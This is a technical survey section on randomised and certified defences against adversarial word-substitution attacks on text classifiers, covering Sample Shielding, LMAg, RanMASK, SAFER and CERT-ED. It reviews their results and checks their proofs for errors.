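### Losing the word that carries the sentiment

Random deletion is as likely to remove a useful word as a planted one. Suppose a one-sentence review is positive only because of the word "superb". If the defence deletes 70% of the words, "superb" is missing from 70% of the copies, and the classifier must predict the label from words such as "film" and "the". Deleting 10% would keep "superb" in most copies, but would also keep a single planted word in most copies of an attacked text. No deletion rate can both keep "superb" in most copies and remove a planted word from most copies.

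Longer texts avoid this dilemma if they repeat their message. With 70% of the words deleted, 83% of the copies of a review with five clearly positive words keep at least one of them, and the figure rises to 97% for a review with ten. Deletion can also reverse a text's meaning. With half the words deleted, a quarter of the copies of a review that calls a film "not funny" will keep "funny" and lose "not".

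### Random edits to separate sentences

In *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models*, Swenor and Kalita (2022) combine deletion with other random edits. They assume that a reader can judge the sentiment of a review from a few key sentences. Their algorithm splits the review into sentences, makes seven copies of each and gives every copy five random edits. For each edit, it picks a random word and corrects its spelling if necessary, swaps it for a random WordNet synonym or deletes it. The classifier labels each copy separately, which gives a 12-sentence review 84 votes, and the majority label becomes the label for the review. A faster version picks a random sentence, makes one edit, and repeats this 41 times.

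Swenor and Kalita tested both versions on IMDB film reviews, with 100 reviews per attack (77 for the Kuleshov attack). Accuracy on the original reviews was 80%. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the attacked reviews, averaged over five runs of each defence.

| Attack | What it changes | No defence | Seven copies per sentence | 41 random copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | words, using BERT's suggestions | 33 | 80.8 | 78.4 |
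| DeepWordBug | letters | 34 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Faster genetic attack | words | 44 | 82.2 | 82.8 |
| Kuleshov | 10–30% of words, with synonyms | 0 | 60.0 | 66.2 |
| PWWS | words, using WordNet | 0 | 81.8 | 79.2 |
| TextBugger | letters and words | 6 | 79.2 | 77.0 |
| TextFooler | words, using word vectors | 1 | 83.2 | 80.2 |

Accuracy returned to roughly 80% for every attack except Kuleshov's, but the random edits can hardly be the main reason. A third of the edits are spelling checks, which do not change a correctly spelled synonym, so five edits to a 20-word sentence delete or swap any given word in at most about 16% of the copies. The faster version makes one edit per copy, which lowers the figure to about 3% and leaves nearly all the planted words in place, yet it did almost as well.

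Splitting the review into sentences may explain more of the recovery than the random edits do. If an attacker changes words in four of 12 sentences, 56 of the 84 votes still come from the other eight. Swenor and Kalita do not report a test of splitting without random edits, which would have shown how much the edits add.

They also built the attack texts in advance, against a BERT model trained on IMDB, and then classified the edited sentences with a ready-made sentiment tool whose model they do not name. Accuracy on unattacked reviews was 80%, which is low for BERT. It reached about 92% in other tests, so the tool may have used a different model. If so, many attack texts might have failed even without the defence, as many did against the retrained copies in the test by Si and colleagues.

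The search for good settings is another reason for caution. Against BAE, seven copies per sentence with five edits each gave 79% accuracy, while ten copies with the same number of edits gave 50%. Three more copies from the same random process should make the vote slightly steadier, so a fall of 29 points suggests a problem with the experiment. Swenor and Kalita also report that three of the defended results were significantly higher than the original 80%. But their error margins come from repeating the defence on the same reviews, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of reviews. With only 100 reviews, that uncertainty is about 8 points in either direction.

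### A proof that compares the wrong quantities

Swenor and Kalita also offer a mathematical argument that their defence overcomes attacks. For a review of $N$ sentences with $m$ words each, in which the attacker changes $a$ words, they define the attack's probability as the share of changed words. For the defence, with $l$ copies of each sentence and $k$ edits per copy, they give a second formula:

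$$P_{\text{attack}} = \frac{a}{Nm}, \qquad P_{\text{RPD}} = N\,l\,\frac{m!}{k!\,(m-k)!}$$

They conclude that the defence succeeds because the second quantity is larger. But $P_{\text{RPD}}$ is a count of possible selections, not a probability. For 12 sentences of 20 words, seven copies and five edits, it comes to about 1.3 million, because the fraction with the factorials counts the ways to choose five words from a sentence. Such a count is bound to exceed any share of words.

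For the faster version, they compare $a/(Nm)$ with $k/(Nm)$, where $k$ is now the number of copies, and conclude that the defence wins if it makes more copies than the attacker made changes. For a 30-word review and 41 copies, $k/(Nm)$ is 1.37, so it cannot be a probability either. It is the average number of edits to a given word across all copies.

Even a correct probability of hitting a changed word would not show whether the vote recovers the label. The classifier must get more than half of the copies right, which depends on the classifier and the rest of the text. A random synonym for "swell" might be no less misleading than "swell" itself, and an edit in one copy does not affect the other 40 votes. Swenor and Kalita also model the attacker as changing words at random, whereas real attacks pick the words that matter most. They call for further theoretical work on why randomness helps.

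### Classifying samples of the text

Sample Shielding, from Rusert and Srinivasan's *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (2022), draws 100 random samples from a text, each keeping 30% of the words, classifies every sample and takes a majority vote. The classifier needs no retraining, and the defender needs no synonym list.

They reasoned that attackers change as few words as possible, so a small sample has a good chance of missing the changes. This is true of short texts: if an attack changes four words of a news item, about 24% of the samples contain none of them. But if it changes ten words of a review, only 3% of the samples contain none, and on average the changed words make up the same share of a sample as of the full text. For long texts, the protection must come mostly from breaking up the combination of changed words.

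Rusert and Srinivasan tested the defence with a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT on IMDB, AG News and Yelp, a two-class set of business reviews. They attacked the classifiers with TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PWWS and TextBugger. In their scenario, the attacker works in private on an exact copy of the website's classifier and submits only the finished text, to avoid drawing attention with many queries.

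An attacker who did not know about the sampling ran the attack on the bare classifier. An informed attacker added Sample Shielding to the private copy, with 30 samples per query instead of 100 to save time. In both cases the website drew fresh samples for the submitted text. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates, in per cent, across the three classifiers and four attacks.

| Texts | No defence | Attacker unaware of sampling | Informed attacker |
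|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90–100 | 14–31 | 0–7 |
| Yelp | 85–100 | 21–36 | 1–15 |
| AG News | 50–100 | 13–34 | 0–10 |

Rusert and Srinivasan summarise the results as a fall in attack success rates from 90–100% to 13–36%, and to 1–10% against informed attackers. The starting range leaves out some weaker attacks, such as TextBugger against BERT on AG News, which succeeded only half the time without a defence.

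Accuracy under attack also depended on whether the defence sampled words or whole sentences. For BERT on IMDB, sampling sentences gave about 7 points more accuracy than sampling words, probably because BERT relies on context. On AG News, sentence sampling failed almost completely because an item of about 40 words has too few sentences to choose from. The convolutional network kept 13.2% accuracy under TextFooler with sampled sentences and 77.3% with sampled words. For the LSTM on IMDB, keeping 20–40% of the words worked best, and accuracy under attack fell sharply once the samples contained 60% or more. Rusert and Srinivasan did not test very short texts such as SST-2 sentences, where they expect the defence could do worse.

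### Why informed attackers did worse

Surprisingly, attackers who knew about the defence had less success. Rusert and Srinivasan explain that the random samples gave these attackers unreliable feedback, much as the noise in AdvFooler does.

The researchers' figures also suggest that attacks often found a text that fooled the shielded classifier once but failed to fool it again. They recorded accuracy on the attacker's private copy when the attack finished. For BERT on IMDB under TextFooler, it was only 18%, compared with 80% when the website classified the same kind of text with fresh samples. Across all reported combinations, accuracy on the private copy was between 11% and 64%.

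An attack on a randomised vote can appear to succeed by chance. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 70% of the copies of an altered text made by randomly deleting words. A vote among 30 such copies gives a wrong majority only about 0.6% of the time, but an attack that makes 500 queries on texts like this has a 96% chance of getting at least one. It then stops and submits that text, which the website will almost always classify correctly.

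An attacker could avoid this mistake by classifying each promising text several times before stopping, but Rusert and Srinivasan did not try this. Their informed attacker knew about the sampling but used an attack designed for classifiers without randomness, so they did not test an adaptive attack. An informed attacker could also ignore the sampling and attack the bare classifier, which worked in 13–36% of cases. The lower range is therefore not a realistic estimate of what informed attackers can achieve.

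The two ranges also use different baselines. Rusert and Srinivasan measured the loss from the unshielded classifier's accuracy for the unaware attacker, but from the shielded classifier's lower accuracy for the informed one. With the first baseline, the informed TextFooler attack's success against BERT on AG News would be 18% instead of 8%. The informed attacks still did less damage overall. On Yelp, for example, BERT kept 90% accuracy under informed TextFooler attacks and 69.9% under unaware ones, though the informed tests used only 100 texts per dataset.

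### Masking influential words and filling the gaps

Many of the words that Sample Shielding deletes hardly matter, and the deletions leave the classifier with fragments of text. LMAg, introduced by Xu, Berti-Equille and colleagues (2022) in *In Situ Augmentation for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, masks influential words more often and uses BERT to fill the gaps. It measures a word's influence $w_i$ by the length of a gradient, as RSMI does.

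The method masks about 20% of the words, drawing them at random with weights $w_i^{0.6}$, where $w_i$ is the influence of word $i$. The exponent softens the preference for influential words, so a word with eight times the influence of another gets only about 3.5 times the weight. BERT then predicts the most likely word for every position, which can also change some unmasked words. The method makes ten rewrites this way and takes a vote of the classifier's predictions on them.

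Xu and colleagues masked words at random to protect the original meaning. If the method always masked the most influential words, a film review could lose all its positive or negative adjectives, and BERT might fill the gaps with the opposite sentiment. If "swell" were masked in the bowling-club review, BERT could restore "well scripted", but "poorly scripted" would also be grammatical.

Xu and colleagues tested LMAg on BERT classifiers with five datasets and five attacks. On texts that had fooled the original classifier, LMAg raised accuracy by 51.5 points on average, slightly less than adversarial training (53.7). When the attacks ran against the defended classifier, the gain fell to 17.3 points for LMAg and 6.6 for adversarial training. About two thirds of LMAg's apparent benefit therefore depended on the attacks targeting the undefended classifier. Xu and colleagues consider the harder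 test the realistic one and write that the problem is far from solved.

*MaskPure* makes 11 copies of a text, masks 30% of the words in each at random, fills the gaps with a BERT model trained on the same kind of text, and takes a vote among the copies. When TextFooler attacks were generated afresh against each version of the defence, BERT kept 84.0% accuracy on AG News if the system revealed only the winning label, compared with 16.5% undefended. Accuracy fell to 53.5% when the system returned the average of the copies' scores, which gives an attacker more information. According to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, nobody has published an adaptive attack on MaskPure.

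Later work has also used masking to detect attacks. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) starts with a method that masks and refills every word in turn, and finds that many of these steps are unnecessary because many words do not affect the result. Its improved version, like LMAg, uses gradients to choose which words to mask.

### The extra classifier calls

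All these methods multiply the classifier's work on every text, attacked or not. The table assumes a review of 240 words in 12 sentences, which an ordinary classifier processes once. The last column shows how much text the classifier processes in total, as a multiple of the review's length.

| Method | Classifier calls | Extra calls | Reading, in review lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swenor and Kalita, seven copies per sentence | 84 | 83 | 7 |
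| Swenor and Kalita, 41 random copies | 41 | 40 | 3.4 |
| Sample Shielding, 100 samples | 100 | 99 | 30 |
| Sample Shielding, 30 samples | 30 | 29 | 9 |
| LMAg | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| MaskPure | 11 | 10 | 11 |

LMAg uses one of its calls to find the influential words, and this call takes more compute than usual because it includes a gradient. To fill the gaps, LMAg also runs a language model 10 times and MaskPure runs one 11 times, which roughly doubles their total compute if that model is as large as the classifier. The copies are independent, so an operator with enough hardware can classify them at the same time and avoid most of the delay.

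Fewer copies may be enough. In tests of random synonym swaps with voting on AG News, accuracy levelled off at about ten copies. Sample Shielding's accuracy levelled off at about 50 samples on AG News and 90 on IMDB, perhaps because its samples leave out so much of the text that individual votes vary more.

An attacker who includes the defence in a private copy of the classifier also has to run the extra calls. In an earlier test against BERT, TextFooler needed 1,134 queries per IMDB review. That would mean about 34,000 classifier calls with 30 samples per query, or 113,400 with 100.

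## What random masking and deletion can guarantee

Attack tests show how a defence fared against the attacks tried, and a better attack may succeed more often. A certificate guarantees that no attack within a stated limit can change the classifier's label, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Random masking makes this possible because masked copies of the text vote on the label, and a few changed words can affect only some of those copies. If the leading label is far enough ahead, it wins even when every affected copy switches to another label.

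Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, turned this idea into a method called RanMASK. It adapts Levine and Feizi's defence for image classifiers, which takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on copies of an image with most of the pixels removed. RanMASK needs no synonym list, and its guarantee covers misspellings and arbitrary replacements as well as synonyms.

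### From a vote to a certificate

RanMASK trains the classifier on texts with a fixed share of the words masked, chosen at random each time. It uses the same mask token that BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained with, so these models can already partly work around the gaps. To classify a text of $h$ words, RanMASK takes a vote among the classifier's predictions on many copies, each of which keeps $k$ random words and masks the rest.

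Let $p$ be the share of all possible masked copies that get the leading label, and suppose an attacker changes $d$ words. A copy that masks all $d$ of them is the same before and after the attack, so its label cannot change. Only copies that keep at least one changed word can switch. There are $\binom{h}{k}$ ways to choose the words to keep, and $\binom{h-d}{k}$ of them avoid the changed words. The attack can therefore affect a share of the copies equal to

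$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{h-d}{k}}{\binom{h}{k}}$$

In the worst case, all the affected copies had the leading label and lose it. At least $p - \Delta$ of the copies still have that label after the attack, so it keeps its majority if

$$p - \Delta > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This holds for any classifier and any choice of $d$ words.

Take a news item of 44 words and a masking rate of 90%, which leaves four words in each copy. There are 135,751 ways to choose four words from 44. If an attacker changes five words, 82,251 of these choices avoid all five, so

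$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{82{,}251}{135{,}751} \approx 0.39$$

and $p$ must exceed about 0.89.

Longer texts have too many possible copies to label them all. A 230-word review has about $10^{31}$ copies with 23 words left. Zeng and colleagues therefore draw 5,000 random copies and calculate a lower limit for $p$ that holds with 95% confidence. If 4,550 of the 5,000 copies (91%) get the leading label, the lower limit is about 90.3%, just enough for five changed words in the news item. With only 100 copies, 91 of which get that label, the lower limit is about 85%, enough for four. At this confidence level, the limit may be too high for up to one text in twenty.

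### A correction factor that assumes random changes

Zeng and colleagues consider the condition above too strict, because some of the affected copies may not have had the leading label in the first place. They multiply $\Delta$ by a factor $\beta$, the share of copies with the leading label among those that keep at least one changed word:

$$p - \beta\Delta > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

This is correct for one particular set of changed words, but a certificate has to hold for every set, and $\beta$ depends on which words the attacker changes. Zeng and colleagues estimated $\beta$ by placing the changes at random, found that it was almost equal to $p$, and used $p$ in its place in all their experiments. With this substitution, $p$ has to exceed only 0.83 for five changed words in the news item.

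| Changed words | Share of copies affected | $p$ needed, strict | $p$ needed, with the factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 0.51 | impossible | impossible |

We can't learn anything about the classifier from the close match between $\beta$ and $p$. Every copy keeps the same number of words, so a random set of $d$ positions overlaps with each copy with the same probability, $\Delta$. Averaged over all such sets, $\beta$ therefore equals $p$ exactly for any classifier and any text. But an attacker picks the words that matter, and copies that keep those words are more likely to have the leading label, so $\beta$ can be as high as 1 for the attacker's choice.

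An invented example shows how the tighter condition can fail. Suppose five words of the news item reveal its topic. The classifier gives the leading label to all 53,500 copies that keep at least one of these words and to three quarters of the other 82,251. Then $p$ is about 0.85, which is above 0.83, so RanMASK certifies the item against any five changed words. An attacker replaces those five words with words that suggest another topic, and all 53,500 copies switch labels. The original label keeps about 45% of the copies and loses if the rest agree on one other label. The strict condition would have certified the item against only four changed words.

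The tighter figure is therefore an estimate for randomly placed changes, not a worst-case guarantee. A valid correction would need the largest value of $\beta$ over all 1,086,008 sets of five positions in the item. At this length the factor usually adds one word to the certificate, so the error is small, but any overstatement makes the guarantee invalid.

### RanMASK's certificates and attack tests

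With RoBERTa as the classifier, Zeng and colleagues certified over half of 1,000 AG News texts against any five changed words, at masking rates of 90% and 95%. On SST-2, they certified over half of the sentences against any two changed words, at masking rates that lowered clean accuracy by about ten points. Both figures count misclassified texts as failures. Both also rely on the correction factor, so strict figures would probably be somewhat lower. When *CERT-ED* repeated the AG News test on the full test set, RanMASK's median certificate at 90% masking covered four words, though differences in training could also explain the gap.

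Zeng and colleagues then attacked RoBERTa with and without the defence, which used a vote among 100 copies. The table shows accuracy under attack in per cent. DeepWordBug changes letters instead of whole words.

| Texts and masking | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 90% | 15.8 → 55.1 | 26.7 → 41.1 | 33.0 → 57.5 |
| IMDB, 30% | 0.5 → 18.0 | 0.0 → 17.0 | 48.5 → 66.0 |
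| SST-2, 30% | 5.4 → 12.9 | 6.2 → 11.4 | 17.0 → 27.5 |
| SST-2, 30%, unlikely words masked more often | 5.4 → 23.4 | 6.2 → 22.8 | 17.0 → 41.7 |

Part of these gains may come from the vote hindering the attack's search, as it probably did in the tests of RSMI.

For the SST-2 rows, Zeng and colleagues attacked a model with 30% masking, not the one with the two-word certificates. They chose this rate to preserve clean accuracy, and the model's median certificate covers one word. At that rate, all of an attacker's words survive in about half of the copies. In the last row, the method therefore masks words more often if a language model gives them a low probability in context, as it tends to for an attacker's substitutes. This roughly doubled accuracy under the two word-level attacks, but it removes the certificate. The proof requires every choice of $k$ words to be equally likely whatever the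 text contains, and here an attacker can influence which words the method masks.

On AG News, BERT-Attack left only 41.1% of texts correctly classified, although RanMASK had certified more than half against five changed words. If the test samples were similar, some certified texts must have been misclassified. The attack may have changed more than five words in them, and the correction factor may have made some certificates wrong.

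Under TextFooler attack, RanMASK kept 30.4% accuracy on news items of 11 to 20 words and 66.3% on items of more than 50. Accuracy showed no such trend with length on SST-2, which consists of sentences from film reviews. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a longer news item contains more words about its topic, while a longer review sentence has few extra words that express a verdict.

### What a certificate leaves open

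A certificate concerns only the stability of a label, so a wrong label can be certified. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy, the share of texts whose labels are both correct and certified.

The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who changes $d+1$ words, which is a serious limit on long texts. TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words in IMDB reviews, or about 14 words in a review of average length. In the *CERT-ED* tests, RanMASK's median certificate for IMDB covered two words.

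The guarantee can cover edits that should change the label. If it allows changes to any two words in a one-sentence review, it covers replacing "superb" with "dreadful", and a classifier with a valid certificate for that sentence would still call it positive. *CERT-ED* acknowledges that a few edits can alter the meaning in sentiment analysis, which may depend on a single adjective, and contrasts this with fake news detection, where the evidence is spread across the text.

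Another limitation is that the proof covers a vote over all possible copies, while the running system samples a limited number of them. In a two-class task, if an attack within the certified limit leaves 51% of all copies classified with the original label, a vote among 1,000 random copies still picks the wrong label about a quarter of the time.

### Certificates for a known synonym set

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) limits the attacker's choice of replacement words instead of the number of changes. Its certificate holds even if the attacker replaces every word of a text, provided each replacement comes from a synonym table the defender knows in advance.

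The method links synonyms into groups, so that a synonym's synonyms belong to the same group. For each word $x$, the sampling set $P_x$ contains the members of its group closest to $x$, up to 100. To make a random copy of a text, the method replaces every word with one drawn uniformly at random from that word's sampling set.

As with Dirichlet mixtures, a swap has no effect if the two words have the same sampling set. All words in a group of up to 100 share one set, but in larger groups the sets can differ. Let $q_x$ be the smallest share of $P_x$ that also belongs to the sampling set of one of the word's synonyms. For a text of $L$ words, an attack can then change the share of votes for any label by at most

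$$Q = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{L} q_{x_i}$$

The leading label's probability could fall by $Q$ and the runner-up's could rise by $Q$, so the certificate requires a lead of more than $2Q$. If ten words of a review have an overlap of 0.98 and the rest have identical sets, $Q$ is about 0.18 and the lead has to exceed 37 percentage points. If the overlap for those ten words is 0.9, $Q$ rises to 0.65 and no lead can exceed $2Q$.

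With BERT, SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB. With a convolutional network it reached 81.16%, compared with 79.74% for the better of two earlier methods that calculate the range of possible outputs layer by layer. The convolutional network's certified accuracy fell to about 65% when the sampling sets were limited to 20 words, because the sets overlapped too little, and also when the limit was 1,000, because the copies differed too much from the original text.

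Ye and colleagues also prove that their bounds are the tightest possible given only the model's vote shares. RanMASK's $\beta$ is additional information about the model, so its value has to come from the most harmful set of words.

Zeng and colleagues object that a defender cannot know which synonyms an attacker will use, and a single substitute from outside SAFER's synonym table voids its certificate for a text. RanMASK avoids this weakness but can certify only a few changes. The choice between the two therefore depends on whether the defender can better predict which words an attacker will substitute or how many.

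### Inserted, deleted and reordered words

RanMASK and SAFER compare two texts position by position. If an attacker adds "Yesterday" to the start of a news item, every other word moves one place, and nearly all positions count as changed. Zeng and colleagues argue that RanMASK could in theory handle insertions by adding blank placeholders to the original text, but they rule out a certificate against deletions.

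*Text-CRS* uses a different kind of noise for each type of change. It samples synonyms to protect against substitutions, shuffles words against reordering, adds normally distributed noise to the word vectors against insertions, and sets random vectors to zero against deletions. It averaged 81.7% certified accuracy in tests on AG News, IMDB and Amazon reviews.

The certificates in *Text-CRS* limit how far the vectors may change and how far the words may move in total, and *CERT-ED* shows that the second limit is very restrictive. To represent deleting the first word of an $n$-word text, *Text-CRS* moves that word $n-1$ places to the end and moves each of the others forward by one. The total is $2(n-1)$ places, but the shuffling noise can certify at most $n$. For a 40-word text, the deletion requires 78 places and the certificate allows 40. In any text longer than two words, the certificate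 therefore cannot cover even one deletion or insertion at an arbitrary position. It may still cover a deletion near the end, where few words move. The 81.7% does not mean that most texts are safe from an arbitrary inserted or deleted word.

*CERT-ED* certifies edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. It deletes each word independently with probability $p_{\text{del}}$ and closes the gaps, so texts of different lengths can produce the same copy. Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ words. With probability $p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$, a copy omits all of them and looks exactly like a copy of the original. The attack can therefore change any label's share of the votes by at most $1 - p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}$. If the leading label has a share of at least $\mu_1$ and the runner-up at most $\mu_2$, the largest number of edits that the method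 can certify is

$$r = \left\lfloor \log_{p_{\text{del}}}\!\left(1 - \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{2}\right) \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Replacements are the worst case, so the same $r$ covers any mixture of inserted, deleted and replaced words.

With 90% deletion and a lead of 95 points, the formula gives a guarantee against up to six edits. A unanimous vote still gives only six, because the deletion rate limits the guarantee. The maximum is three edits at 80% deletion and 13 at 95%. A higher rate helps only if the classifier can still recognise the category from the few words that remain.

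The table compares median certificates for RoBERTa when both methods remove 90% of the words.

| Texts | Average length in words | RanMASK, replaced words | *CERT-ED*, edits of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 4 | 3 |
| IMDB | 231 | 2 | 2 |
| SpamAssassin (spam emails) | 228 | 6 | 6 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 6 | 6 |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 4 | 5 |

When *CERT-ED* and RanMASK guarantee robustness to the same number of edits, *CERT-ED*'s guarantee is stronger because it covers more kinds of change. RanMASK did better on short news items, probably because its masks preserve the positions of the remaining words. *CERT-ED* also counts the texts each guarantee covers, and on SatNews reports up to $10^{10}$ times as many as for RanMASK at the same accuracy. This ratio overstates the practical advantage against synonym attacks. For texts as long as those in SatNews,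 allowing one more edit multiplies the count by about $10^7$, and nearly all of the added texts are nonsense that no synonym attack would produce.

*CERT-ED* did better than RanMASK on all five datasets against attacks that replace words. Under TextFooler, it kept 56.1% accuracy on AG News, compared with 48.5% for RanMASK and 22.1% without a defence. On IMDB, the two defences were almost level, at 54.0% and 53.0%. RanMASK did better on AG News against Clare, which also inserts words, with 77.3% compared with 67.9%. But the ten-minute limit on attacks favoured RanMASK because it is slower and allowed only 4,253 queries on average, compared with 8,891 for *CERT-ED*. Deleting words leaves shorter copies to process than masking them, which also speeds up certification. Certifying an IMDB review took 3.3 seconds with *CERT-ED* and 13.3 seconds with RanMASK.

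A fixed deletion rate suits some texts badly. The spam emails had already reached the ceiling of six edits, although long emails would probably remain recognisable with even fewer words. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the rate rise with the length $h$ of the text:

$$p_{\text{del}}(h) = \max\!\left(p_{\min},\ 1 - \frac{K}{h}\right)$$

Here $p_{\min}$ is the lowest permitted rate and $K$ is the number of words that a text of average length keeps at that rate. If $p_{\min}$ is 0.9 and the average length is 230, $K$ is 23. A text of 460 words loses 95% of its words and keeps 23 on average. The higher rate raises the maximum number of replaced words from 6 to 13. A 115-word text would lose only 80% of its words under the second part of the formula, so the minimum of 90% applies.

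The proof is harder than for a fixed rate, because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate. The method checks every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements that adds up to $r$. For each one, it calculates the lowest possible share for the leading label and the highest for the runner-up. A second version, AdaptDel+, divides texts into groups by length and searches for the best rate for each group.

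Across four datasets, the two versions increased the mean number of certified edits by an average of more than 50% compared with fixed-rate methods. The median number of texts covered by the guarantee grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude, which is only four or five more edits in texts of a few hundred words. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for whether a change preserves the meaning, which is what matters in an attack.

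### Smoothing a large language model

*CluCERT* applies the approach to GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model that the researchers could only query. A language model first shortens the text to its most informative words. The method then replaces words at random positions with synonyms from WordNet and similar sources, so that GPT-3.5 receives readable sentences. Finally, the method groups the resulting copies by meaning and takes a vote only within the largest group.

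The certificate multiplies RanMASK's $\Delta$ by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and requires a lead of more than $2\gamma\Delta$. On average, it covered 3.51 changed words on AG News, 1.58 on SST-2 and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. RanMASK averaged 2.78, 1.24 and 0.80 on the same shortened texts.

These figures are hard to accept as guarantees. They count changes to the shortened text, but an attacker changes the original. Changing one word of the original could lead the language model to keep different words, so that the shortened text changes in several places. The proof also assumes that two texts produce the same copy whenever the method has replaced the words at all the changed positions. This is true if the replacement is a blank mask, but the synonyms that WordNet lists depend on the word being replaced. If an attacker has changed "well" to "swell", the method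 looks up synonyms of "swell", and the attacker's choice still affects the copy. A value of $\gamma$ below 1 adds an assumption about the attack, much as $\beta$ does in RanMASK.

In attack tests, which do not depend on the proof, TextBugger succeeded against Vicuna on 29.8% of AG News texts with *CluCERT* as the defence and 47.1% with RanMASK. On SST-2, the rates were 41.3% and 52.3%.

### Bounding the model's sensitivity without sampling

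*S-GBT* avoids random copies altogether, so its guarantee involves no sampling error. Like SAFER, it assumes that the attacker's substitutes come from a known set, in this case a word's nearest neighbours within a fixed distance. It limits how far the network's output can move when a swap shifts the input numbers by $\delta_j$:

$$|F_i(x') - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\,|\delta_j|\,|\delta_k|$$

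The first sum is Bouri and Saoud's limit, and $T$ is the added bound on how quickly the sensitivity changes. The prediction is safe if no permitted swap can move the outputs far enough to reverse the order of the top two labels.

The second sum is never negative, so adding it can only loosen the limit that $M$ already provides. A second-order term would tighten the result if the first sum used the network's actual sensitivity at $x$, but $M$ is the maximum over all inputs. Any benefit of $T$ therefore probably comes from training, which penalises large values of both $M$ and $T$ and so produces a smoother network.

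The main result in *S-GBT* is a certified robust accuracy of 90.7% on Yahoo, about 23.4% more than the earlier method. This is probably a share of the texts that the network already classified correctly, as in the paper's IMDB results. Erkul and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of only 74.7% on Yahoo! Answers even with BERT, and *S-GBT* covers only LSTMs and convolutional networks, which usually do worse. The *S-GBT* formulas have to follow every operation inside a network, so each new architecture needs its own derivation, whereas a vote over masked or shortened copies works with any classifier that returns a label.

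## What the defences cost in accuracy on ordinary text

Most texts that reach a classifier are not attacks, but a defence that masks or swaps words alters these too. The resulting loss of accuracy is easiest to see with RanMASK, where it grows with the masking rate. Zeng and colleagues trained RoBERTa at a range of rates and recorded clean accuracy and the median certificate, which is the number of changed words that the guarantee covers for at least half of the texts.

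| Words masked | AG News, clean accuracy (%) | AG News, certified words | SST-2, clean accuracy (%) | SST-2, certified words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | – | – | 92.4 | 1 |
| 40% | 96.2 | 1 | 91.2 | 1 |
| 50% | 95.7 | 1 | 89.3 | 1 |
| 60% | 95.7 | 2 | 84.3 | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5 | 2 | 83.3 | 2 |
| 80% | 92.0 | 3 | 81.4 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 5 | 49.6 | none |
| 95% | 85.8 | 5 | – | – |

On AG News, certifying the first two words does not measurably lower accuracy, since undefended RoBERTa scored about 94% in the same paper's attack tests. Raising the rate from 60% to 90% certifies three more words but lowers accuracy by 4.6 points. Raising it to 95% lowers accuracy by another 5.3 points and certifies no more words. On SST-2, certifying a second word lowers accuracy by 9.1 points. Each accuracy comes from 1,000 texts, so differences of about a point may be chance. The certificates also rely on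 the correction factor that slightly overstates some of them.

### Why topic survives masking and sentiment does not

The difference comes from how many words indicate the correct label. For example, a 44-word news item might contain ten words that indicate its topic. Masking 90% of the words leaves four in each copy, and 66% of the copies keep at least one of the ten. If a 20-word review sentence has only two words that express a judgement, the same masking rate leaves two words in each copy, and only 19% of the copies keep at least one judgement word.

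The collapse on SST-2 at 90% masking more likely happened in training than in the vote over masked copies. The accuracy of 49.6% is chance level for two classes, and Zeng and colleagues report that they could not train a model at that rate. Most of the masked training sentences probably had no words left that supported their label. Zeng and colleagues explain the collapse by the loss of a sentence's only positive word, such as "love", from most copies. But that would make accuracy collapse soon after 50% masking, and the classifier still got 81.4% of sentences right at 80%. If the votes from copies without "love" split evenly, the few copies that keep the word decide the result.

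The accuracy loss also varies with text length within a single task. At 90% masking, a news item of 11 to 20 words keeps one or two words, and RanMASK's clean accuracy on such items appears to have been 80.0%, compared with 93.1% for undefended RoBERTa. The gap was 1 to 3 points on items of 21 to 50 words, but about 5 points on longer ones.

Zeng and colleagues report that RanMASK lowered accuracy by an average of 2.07 points across three datasets. Accuracy fell by 4.1 points on AG News and 3.6 on SST-2 but rose by 1.5 on IMDB. The IMDB figures are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a test on 200 reviews, so the gain would mean about three more reviews classified correctly. The SST-2 loss came with the version that masks improbable words more often. Uniform masking at the same 30% rate lowered accuracy there by only 1.5 points but protected the classifier much less. On SNLI, where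 the classifier judges whether one sentence in a pair follows from the other, masking just 15% of the words lowered accuracy by 3.4 points.

### Five defences under the same attack

The best comparison of how much accuracy the defences lose on ordinary text comes from the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues. They built every defence on BERT, measured clean accuracy on the whole test set and attacked 1,000 texts per dataset. Besides the limits on substitutes and changed words, they capped the attacker's queries at 50 per word of text, or 2,200 for a 44-word news item. The attacker took synonyms from counter-fitted vectors, and the defenders took theirs from ordinary GloVe vectors.

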